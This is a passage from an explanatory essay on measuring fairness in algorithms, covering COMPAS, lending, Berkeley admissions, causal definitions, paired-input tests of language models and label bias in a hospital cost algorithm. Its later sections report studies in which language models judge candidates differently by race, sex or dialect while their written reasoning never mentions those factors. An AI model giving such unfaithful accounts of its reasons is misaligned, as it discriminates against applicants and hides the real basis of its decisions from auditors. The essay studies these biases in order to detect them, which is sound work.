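Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that a higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a lower threshold, which is discrimination, or that more of its members are high-risk.

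In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If a 25% risk of rearrest were the right threshold for detention, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants it should release, and release some Black defendants it should detain. If most victims of crime live in the same community as the offender, both communities could be worse off.

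False positive rates can also become equal in perverse ways. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The Black false positive rate fell, and it matched the white rate when the predictions were barely better than random. The Black rate would also fall if prosecutors began charging many low-risk Black people with minor drug offences and courts released them before trial, although this policy would hurt Black people.

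The gap in Broward County may still reflect bias. Rearrests are an imperfect record of crime, and if police arrest one group more readily, the risk estimates are wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this, and also that past discrimination contributes to real differences in offending, but they argue that error rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it did not pass.

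### Coins and people

In the court example, the groups reoffend at different rates. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagined a case without that difference. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 50%. It is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to anyone.

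The people can be divided between two rooms. With invented numbers, half the coins in the first room have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second room, the chances are 60% and 40%. On average, half the coins in each room will land heads. But among people whose coins land tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. In Hedden's own version, the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria he considered and satisfies only calibration. He concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

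Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example differs from most predictions about people. One can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often they reoffend. It has to estimate the risk from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because people have some right to be treated as individuals. Equal error rates may therefore be necessary for fair predictions of this kind, even if they are unnecessary for coins.

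This reply finds a real gap in Hedden's argument, but it claims only that a criterion may be necessary, without showing that it is. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen of Aarhus University criticizes the argument from the other direction in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), arguing that even calibration is unnecessary.

A coin's label contains everything about its chances, but a person's estimated risk depends on which features the developer collected. If those features predict little about one group, its scores will cluster around the group's average, like the coins in the second room. The same gap in error rates could therefore come from a real difference between groups or from poor information about one of them.

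Poor information does not seem to explain the large gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated how often the predictions ranked a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't. The figure was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants.

### Bias from information left out

A dishonest lender can exploit this dependence on features. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without using race. It scores people only by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. This works if Black and white people in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, and if Black applicants tend to live where defaults are more common.

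For example, suppose the bank approves anyone with an estimated default risk of 12% or less, and the mix of finances within each neighbourhood is the same for both races:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Black applicants | 100 | 900 |
| Risk, given a person's own finances | 4% for half, 16% for half | 4% for half, 36% for half |
| Bank's score | 10% | 20% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

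The scores are perfectly calibrated by group. Among people with a score of 10%, a tenth of each race would default, and among those with a score of 20%, a fifth would. But the bank refuses 450 Black applicants who have a 4% risk of default based on their finances. If it had used everyone's finances, it would have approved 500 people of each race. It would have made the same 1,000 loans with about 40 defaults instead of 100, so it is giving up money in order to discriminate.

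The bank would fail other tests, since it approves 90% of white applicants and only 10% of Black ones, and its error rates are very unequal. But it could reply that its Black applicants live in riskier areas and that the gap reflects a difference in risk, as in the court example. An auditor who has only records of applicants' groups, scores and defaults could not refute this. Those records would look the same if everybody in South really had a 20% risk and there were no better information to collect.

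The auditor can expose the bank only with the features that the bank left out. If income predicts default among people with the same score, the bank ignored useful information, and the auditor can check whom the omission disadvantaged. The auditor also needs outcomes for people like those the bank refused, and these may not exist. The result does not establish intent, because an inexperienced developer could have left out income by accident.

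Leaving out group membership can also cause bias, though a test can detect it. COMPAS scores did not take sex into account, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven were about as likely to reoffend as men with a five. Checking calibration separately for men and women reveals this bias because the missing feature, sex, is the one that defines the groups. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court has accepted the practice.

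Risk categories can also hide bias. Tools often report "low", "medium" or "high" risk instead of a number, and a developer could set a lower cut-off for "high" in one group than in the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that the categories can still be calibrated, even though some people in one group are detained while equally risky people in the other go free.

### Asking what caused the gap

Because the same numbers can have different causes, Kilbertus and colleagues define discrimination by its causes. They use a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Someone then has to decide which variables are "resolving", meaning that group membership influences them in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows runs from group membership to the score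 without passing through a resolving variable.

If wealth is resolving, the lending score in Scenario II has no unresolved discrimination, because the group affects it only through wealth. In Scenario I, the group also affects the score through the language people speak at home, so the discrimination is unresolved unless language is resolving too. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational test can determine in general whether a score has unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving.

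They also offer a more permissive definition. It allows group membership to affect the score unless the effect passes through a particular proxy, such as a person's name. A score R is free of discrimination based on a proxy Z if, for any two values z and z′,

P(R | do(Z = z)) = P(R | do(Z = z′))

The "do" means setting the proxy to that value by intervention, for example by changing the name on an application, rather than selecting people who already have that name.

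Deleting the proxy from the inputs may not be enough to meet this condition. Suppose past employers passed over people with certain names (Z = 1), which cost each of them two years of work experience, X. Then

X = αA + βZ + other causes, with β = −2

A score based on experience alone would carry the old discrimination forward, but a score proportional to X − βZ would correct for it by adding two years back for the people who lost them. The designer needs the name and the value of β to make this correction.

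*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) connects such definitions to the law. A direct effect of race on a decision resembles what US law calls disparate treatment. An indirect effect, through something like education, raises the question of disparate impact, where an employer may defend a requirement as necessary for the business. Splitting a gap into these parts would show how much of it such a defence could cover. Plečko and Bareinboim show that statistical measures alone cannot separate these parts, even with unlimited data. They also prove that training a model to have no gap between groups is almost never enough to control the separate causal effects.

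All of this depends on the graph. The data rarely establish which arrows belong in it, so experts have to supply them, and the experts may disagree. The analyst usually has to assume that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables at once. Which paths are acceptable is a moral question. It is also unclear what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping everything else the same, which is one reason Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on names and other proxies.

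Kilbertus (2021) explains in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that a model can be fair according to the wrong graph but unfair in use. He developed tools that calculate how unfair a model could become if an unrecorded factor had an influence of a given size. These calculations indicate how misleading a wrong graph could be, but they do not identify the right one.

### The Berkeley admissions

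In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, received graduate applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women, and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. When the statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues examined each department separately, they found no significant pattern of bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated.

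Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected that comparing men and women within a department can mislead if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose half of a department's male applicants have strong technical skills. The department admits 60% of these men and 20% of the others, so it admits 40% of men overall. Suppose also that only women with strong skills apply. If the department treated them like men with the same skills, it would admit 60% of them. If it admits only 40%, it is discriminating against them, but the records show equal admission rates for men and women.

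In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) worked out what can be concluded from the records with and without such hidden factors. They considered several causal definitions of fairness, all of which concern whether sex affects the decision other than through the choice of department.

If there are no hidden factors, all these definitions lead to the same test: whether admission rates within each department are the same for both sexes. A clear difference means the process is unfair, but equal rates do not quite prove it is fair, because sex could still affect individual decisions. For example, a department could flip a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. Each applicant's decision would then depend on their sex, even though both sexes had the same chance of admission.

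If hidden factors may affect both department and admission, unequal rates within a department no longer prove anything. But the data can still rule out fairness in extreme cases. Write M for the department and D = 1 for admission. If sex has no direct effect on decisions, then for every department m,

maxₐ P(M = m, D = 1 | A = a) + maxₐ P(M = m, D = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

Here maxₐ means the larger of the two values for men and women. Suppose 70% of all male applicants apply to physics and get in, while 60% of all female applicants apply to physics and are turned down. The sum is 1.3. If physics ignored sex, at least 70% of men would be good enough for it and at least 60% of women would not be. Men and women would then have to differ in how well they suit the department. The model's assumption that no hidden factor is linked to sex rules this out, so sex must affect the decision directly.

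Bhadane and colleagues applied this test to the records of Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and every one satisfied the inequality. They concluded that fairness is undecidable from these records, because either a fair or an unfair process could have produced them. Allowing for complications such as missing applicants would only widen the range of possible explanations.

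The test is also very weak in a setting like this. The sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the men, or more than half of the women, apply to the same department. Otherwise, the data will satisfy the inequality however badly the committees behave. A record of each applicant's qualifications would help much more than data on more applicants.

### When causal rules lead to bad decisions

Requiring decisions to satisfy a causal definition of fairness might be unwise even if everyone agreed on the causes. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college choosing among 100,000 applicants. In their model, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both students' preparation and their test scores. The college sees only race and test scores, and values both diversity and the number of students who graduate.

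For each causal definition that the researchers tried, some other policy would have given the college both more graduates and more diversity than the best policy that satisfied the definition. They prove that, under mild conditions, the same is true for most of the definitions in almost every possible population. An exception is a rule requiring that equal shares of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted, which can be compatible with a good policy, though not in their college example.

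Under two of the definitions, the college had to hold a lottery. One was counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant's chance of admission be the same, on average, as it would have been if the applicant had belonged to another race. If the applicant with the highest chance of admission had belonged to another race, she might have had any of a range of test scores. Her actual chance must equal the average of the chances attached to those scores. Since none of those chances can be higher than hers, their average can equal hers only if they are all the same as hers. Repeating the argument for the other applicants gives everyone the same chance, whatever their score.

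The proof requires that a change of race could lead to any test score. If the change instead shifted everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the rule by using thresholds that differ by that number. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform shift would be unusual.

These results count against using causal definitions as fixed rules for making decisions, but the definitions may still help explain why a gap exists. The expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, makes the same objection to both statistical and causal rules. It recommends that designers compare the likely consequences of different policies and choose openly between goals such as diversity and academic preparation. That approach also needs causal knowledge, because the college must estimate who would graduate if admitted.

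## Tests that change one attribute at a time

An auditor who can query the lender's model can tell the two lending scenarios apart with a few applications, which no output test can do. She changes the applicant's home language and nothing else, then submits both versions. The score changes by two points in Scenario I but stays the same in Scenario II, because that model uses only wealth.

In a paired-input test, the tester gives a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name or a pronoun, and compares the answers. Because the tester changes nothing else, any consistent difference in the answers must be caused by that sign. An auditor who only observes past decisions would also have to rule out everything else that differs between the groups.

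Pairing also makes small gaps easier to find. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 CVs, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Write n₁ for the number of CVs that the model accepts only with the man's name, and n₂ for the number it accepts only with the woman's. The gap in selection rates is (n₁ − n₂)/1,000, and the usual significance test for paired answers, McNemar's test, calculates

z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

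As before, a z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If the model accepts 460 of 1,000 CVs in both versions, 60 only with the man's name and 20 only with the woman's, its selection rates are 52% and 48%. The z is then 4.5. If the same rates had come from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with different CVs, the ordinary test would give a z of only 1.8, and the gap could be due to chance.

If 40 CVs succeed only with a man's name and another 40 only with a woman's, the average difference in success rates is zero, even though the name may have decided 80 cases. Some systems also give slightly random answers, so the tester has to submit each version of a CV several times to learn whether the name or chance changed the result.

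### From landlords to language models

Researchers first ran paired tests on people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used them to study how minority home buyers and renters fared, according to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*. In a later experiment, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to about 150 car dealerships, in pairs whose members differed in race or sex. The testers wore similar clothes and followed a script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their offers to white men.

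Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs. CVs with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience.

The method works better on software than on people. An employer who receives the same CV under two names may notice, but a model can process thousands of pairs without the first answer affecting the second. Recruitment companies have begun using language models, the programs behind chatbots, to screen applicants, and much of the recent work concerns these models.

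### What a name stands for

A difference in answers shows that the name mattered, but not why. Employers may have taken Emily and Lakisha as signs of social class, or preferred familiar names. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, the philosopher Weinberger (2023) recounts that Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not recognise them as such. They also offered evidence against the explanations based on class and familiarity, but the debate has continued.

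Testers can sometimes examine a language model's internal activity to find out why changing an attribute changes its output. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added an alumni group to anonymous CVs, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, but the colleges differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students. So the researchers used a separate set of texts to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes Black people from white people, and set it to a neutral midpoint. Most of the preference disappeared, which suggests that the models were treating the college as a sign of race. This check requires access to the model's internal activity, which an auditor who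 can only submit inputs and read outputs does not have.

### Whether race or sex can change alone

A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's race or sex while everything else stays fixed, even in theory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise this objection to causal graphs, which assume that one can change one arrow without changing the others. A graph of the Berkeley admissions, for example, treats choice of department as an effect of sex, separate from sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the pattern of men applying to mathematics and women to the humanities is part of what sex is as a social status. Measuring the effect of sex without such patterns makes no more sense than measuring the effect of being Catholic without the Pope, Sunday Mass and the resurrection.

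They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not the kind of discrimination that worries people, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because so much else depends on sex. If so, a test that removes everything that depends on sex also removes what made the treatment wrong. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already argued that calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it, so a difference between two versions of a case is not enough to establish discrimination.

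Weinberger replies that these experiments change a signal of race, not anyone's race, and that the signal can be tested separately even if race is a social construct. The value of an authentic painting is also a social construct. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Kohler-Hausmann imagined a society in which commoners step off the pavement for royals, who wear purple capes. Putting a cape on a commoner would not explain the hierarchy, but Weinberger thinks it would be a good test of whether people on that pavement treat royals differently.

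He accepts that the objection succeeds in other cases. For example, an employer might fire a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination, but a woman married to a woman would have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. No experiment can determine which comparison is right. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* makes a similar point about race. It accepts that discrimination can be tested for, but argues that each test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, which researchers rarely state.

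Weinberger's reply seems sufficient when a test finds a difference, because the system has then responded to the signal, whatever race is. The objection is stronger when a test finds no difference. The car buyers all dressed alike and used the same script, so the experiment could not detect dealers who treat people worse for dressing or talking in ways the dealers associate with being Black. Ayres and Siegelman did not try to remove differences in accent. *Testing discrimination in practice* suggests that this choice can be defended in principle because accent is part of how people understand race. It also argues that holding many such traits fixed probably yields a lower bound on discrimination.

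A test can avoid the problem by changing the procedure instead of the person. A journal can randomly send some papers to reviewers with the authors' names and others without, then compare how women's papers do under each system. An auditor could similarly run real applications through a model with and without names and compare each group's selection rates. This would measure the effect of hiding names without requiring anyone to decide what an applicant would be like as a member of another race.

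### Dialect as a sign of race

A test that swaps names on CVs written in standard English also leaves dialect fixed. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues varied dialect without mentioning race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They found broadly consistent results with unpaired tweets in each dialect, which also differ in content. The twelve models they tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all are now old.

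In one experiment, the models decided imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so the figures are better evidence that the models responded to dialect than of how large the effect would be in practice.

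The same models gave nearly the opposite impression when asked openly about African Americans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans only with positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but associated speakers of the dialect only with negative ones, such as "lazy". Developers had trained both models on human ratings of their answers. A comparison with GPT-3, which had no such training, suggests that the training made the open stereotypes more positive but had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

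Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against text that looks like bad English could adequately explain the results.

### Tests that models learn to pass

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, 98% of its answers correctly stated this. It also showed minimal differences between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions.

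The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. A language model instead gets a list of words and assigns each to one of two groups. For groups a and b,

bias = (share of a's words that fit the stereotype of a) + (share of b's words that fit the stereotype of b) − 1

The bias score is 0 if there is no association and 1 if every word follows the stereotype. In one typical answer, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to girls were humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across 33,600 prompts and eight models, Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

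They also gave the models decisions that required a comparison. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Asking a yes-or-no question about each applicant separately can miss this tendency, because the model can answer yes for both. But a forced choice may exaggerate a slight tendency, and employers rarely have exactly two jobs to divide between two people.

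*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared simple tests of gender stereotypes with three writing tasks to see whether such tests predict anything about ordinary use. One simple test used sentence pairs such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she", and checked whether the model could still tell who was overwhelmed. In the writing tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and English exercises about people in 40 occupations. The researchers counted how often the characters were male or female.

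The middle of three sizes of the Llama 2 model was the least biased on all three simple measures. When the researchers applied the same kinds of measure to three writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while choosing a size at random would be expected to succeed in three. Results also did not agree much between the writing tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped exercises. The study covered only seven models and one kind of bias, so it cannot establish that simple tests never predict real behaviour, but it gives developers little reason to choose a model based on such a test.

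### Biases that appear with realistic detail

Even when a test uses the right task, leaving out ordinary details can change the result. Karvonen and Marks asked models to screen real CVs under names that signalled different races and sexes, and told them not to discriminate. With little other context, four freely available models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

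Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also showed gaps of six to nine points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then came back when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This pattern would be hard to predict from any one of the tests.

Whenever a bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture praised diversity, but deleting those phrases made little difference. Hofmann and colleagues found bias in the opposite direction for dialect. A single model might favour a Black-sounding name and also penalise African American English, but the studies used different models and tasks, so they do not establish that any model does both.

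### Reasons a model does not give

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads it can miss bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the indication of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such biases. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, a model writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without, and the system under test decides on both. The method reports an attribute if it shifts decisions significantly and the system cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

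The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found hidden biases that shifted acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and every bias involving sex or race favoured women or minorities. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Few auditors would think to check for some of the biases. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job did not require it, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

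To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 cases, and the method detected the bias in 34. The findings on real models are less certain, since the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the reported effects. The rewritten applications sometimes changed more than the intended attribute, and a quality check that removed 42% of the proposed attributes may not have caught every case. A preference for formal writing may also be acceptable in some settings. The researchers describe their results as candidates for further investigation, not findings of discrimination.

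A model with few hidden biases is not necessarily less biased. One race-related attribute came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. The method excluded many of Grok's biases because they were not hidden.

### What stays the same in both versions

A bank that turned away most Black applicants by scoring people only on their neighbourhood would pass a paired-input test that swapped the names on applications. The test would correctly show that names don't affect the bank's decisions. Changing the neighbourhood would reverse many decisions, but the same would happen at a bank with a good reason to use neighbourhoods, so the result wouldn't show whether their use was justified.

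Identical treatment can also be a mistake. Changing a defendant's sex would not change their COMPAS score, even though the tool overstated women's risk. Wisconsin's separate tools for men and women address that problem, but they could fail a paired-input test because they may score the same record differently. A system that rejects everyone would pass the test. Karvonen and Marks had a similar problem when they told Claude 4 Sonnet to accept only the top 10% of candidates. It rejected nearly all of them, which left little room for acceptance rates to differ between groups, so they used an older model for that experiment.

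Paired answers can show that a system relies directly on a sign of group membership, because a system that ignored the sign would treat both versions alike, apart from random variation. But they can show this only for the signs and situations that someone tried. Arcuschin and colleagues' method widens the search, but it can still miss an attribute that the language model does not suggest. Even a complete search would miss a bias that affects both versions equally. If doctors overlooked a disease in many women, a model trained on their records may learn that the symptoms those women reported are harmless. It will then give the same wrong answer whether the patient's file says "male" or "female".

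## Label bias: records that are wrong for one group

Label bias occurs when errors in recorded labels differ between groups, such as when medical records miss a disease more often in women than in men.

Write T for the true outcome and Y, as before, for the recorded label. Two rates describe how often the labels in a group a are wrong:

P(Y = 0 | T = 1, A = a), the share of true cases that the records miss

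P(Y = 1 | T = 0, A = a), the share of other people whom the records wrongly list as cases

Labels are biased if either rate differs between groups. Random errors that are equally common in every group are ordinary label noise. Earlier research cited in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that models cope fairly well with noise but are sensitive to even modest label bias.

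### A hospital with false records

Suppose doctors at the hospital described earlier have missed 100 of the 300 people in the second group who need extra care, so the records for that group list only 200. The first group's records are still accurate. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people with a recorded need and 10% of everyone else.

| | First group | Second group, judged by the records | Second group, judged by true need |
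|---|---|---|---|
| People in need | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Of these, number flagged | 240 | 160 | 170 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 31% | 24% | 24% |
| Share of flagged people in need | 77% | 67% | 71% |

The model's error rates are equal across the two groups when measured against the records, but when measured against true need, it finds 80% of the people it should in the first group and only 57% in the second. The last column assumes that flags depend only on the record, so the model flags 10 of the 100 people whose need the records missed, the same share as among healthy people.

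The selection rates differ, and their impact ratio of 24/31, or 0.77, is below the warning line. But the hospital can reply that the records show a need in 30% of the first group and only 20% of the second, which seems to justify the gap. The records also suggest that the model flags too many people in the second group, because fewer of the people it flags there have a recorded need. A hospital with accurate records and 200 people in need in its second group could produce the same totals, so no test that uses only groups, decisions and labels can detect this bias.

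The result changes if the model has data on symptoms that the doctors overlooked. If it flagged 80 of the 100 missed people, its true positive rate would be 80% in both groups. But those 80 people would count as false positives when checked against the records, and the second group's false positive rate would appear to be 150/800, or 19%, against 10% in the first. The model would fail the test even though it treats both groups alike.

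Label noise usually distorts the comparison less. If doctors missed a third of the people in need in both groups, and flags again depended only on the record, the true positive rate would be 57% in both. The test would overstate the model's accuracy but correctly show that the groups are equal. Noise can still mislead when true need differs. Suppose 300 people in the first group and 500 in the second need care, and in each group the model flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. If doctors miss a third of the people in need in each group, the recorded false positive rates are 19% and 27.5%, because missed patients make up a larger share of those recorded as healthy in the second group.

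### A care programme that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found label bias in a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

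The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its label was the total cost of a patient's care over the following year. Cost seems a reasonable label because sicker people generally receive more care. The algorithm did not use race as a feature, and its scores were roughly calibrated for cost across races. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

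The bias appeared when the researchers compared the scores with illness instead. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, and white patients had 3.8. A count of illnesses depends on doctors' diagnoses, which could also be biased, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

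Scores could be calibrated for cost and biased for illness because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The bills were accurate, but they understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Trust and doctors' attitudes may also matter. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

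Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real model could only predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the label was cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was chronic illness. The illness model would be less useful to anyone mainly concerned with spending, because the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

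Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most illnesses would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, and kept the rest of the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

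### Rearrest as a record of reoffending

Hospitals record illness as well as cost, but courts have no comparable record of crime. Developers train and test tools such as COMPAS on rearrests or convictions, so someone who reoffends without getting caught looks the same in the data as someone who never reoffends. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that the likely bias depends on the crime. The limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violence. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

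Nobody knows how many reoffenders escape arrest, so Fogliato and colleagues calculate how many it would take to overturn the result of a bias test. This is a sensitivity analysis. Write α for the share of a group who are hidden reoffenders, meaning that they reoffend and police do not rearrest them. If TP and FN are the shares of the group who have a positive label and whom the model flags and fails to flag, then

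TP / (TP + FN + α) ≤ true TPR ≤ (TP + α) / (TP + FN + α)

The lower limit applies if the model flagged none of the hidden cases, and the upper limit if it flagged all of them. In the hospital's second group, TP is 0.16, FN is 0.04 and α is 0.10, so the true positive rate is at least 0.16/0.30, or 53%. The model flagged only 80 people without a recorded need, so it caught at most 80 of the 100 hidden cases, which gives an upper limit of 240/300, or 80%. An auditor who knew only that doctors had missed 100 people could therefore conclude that the second group fares worse than the first, unless all 80 people flagged without a recorded need did need care.

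For COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues assume for simplicity that police never arrest anyone wrongly and that all hidden reoffenders are white. The second assumption need not hold strictly, because α can also represent how much more common hidden reoffending is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

They use the method to examine a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, both races would reoffend at the same rate, but the gaps in error rates would not disappear. In the Broward County data, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 23% for white defendants and missed 48% of those whom police rearrested. For Black defendants, the false positive rate was higher and COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders. Counting the hidden reoffenders could narrow the gap in false positive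 rates only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of them, and the gap in missed reoffenders only if it had flagged more than 52%. Both cannot be true, so at least one gap must be larger than it appears.

The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated by race is also fragile. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test, depending on those defendants' scores. At about 7%, it would fail whatever their scores. Another test compares the races at each score level. Changing its result took only 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8, and 30 if no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score level could be hidden.

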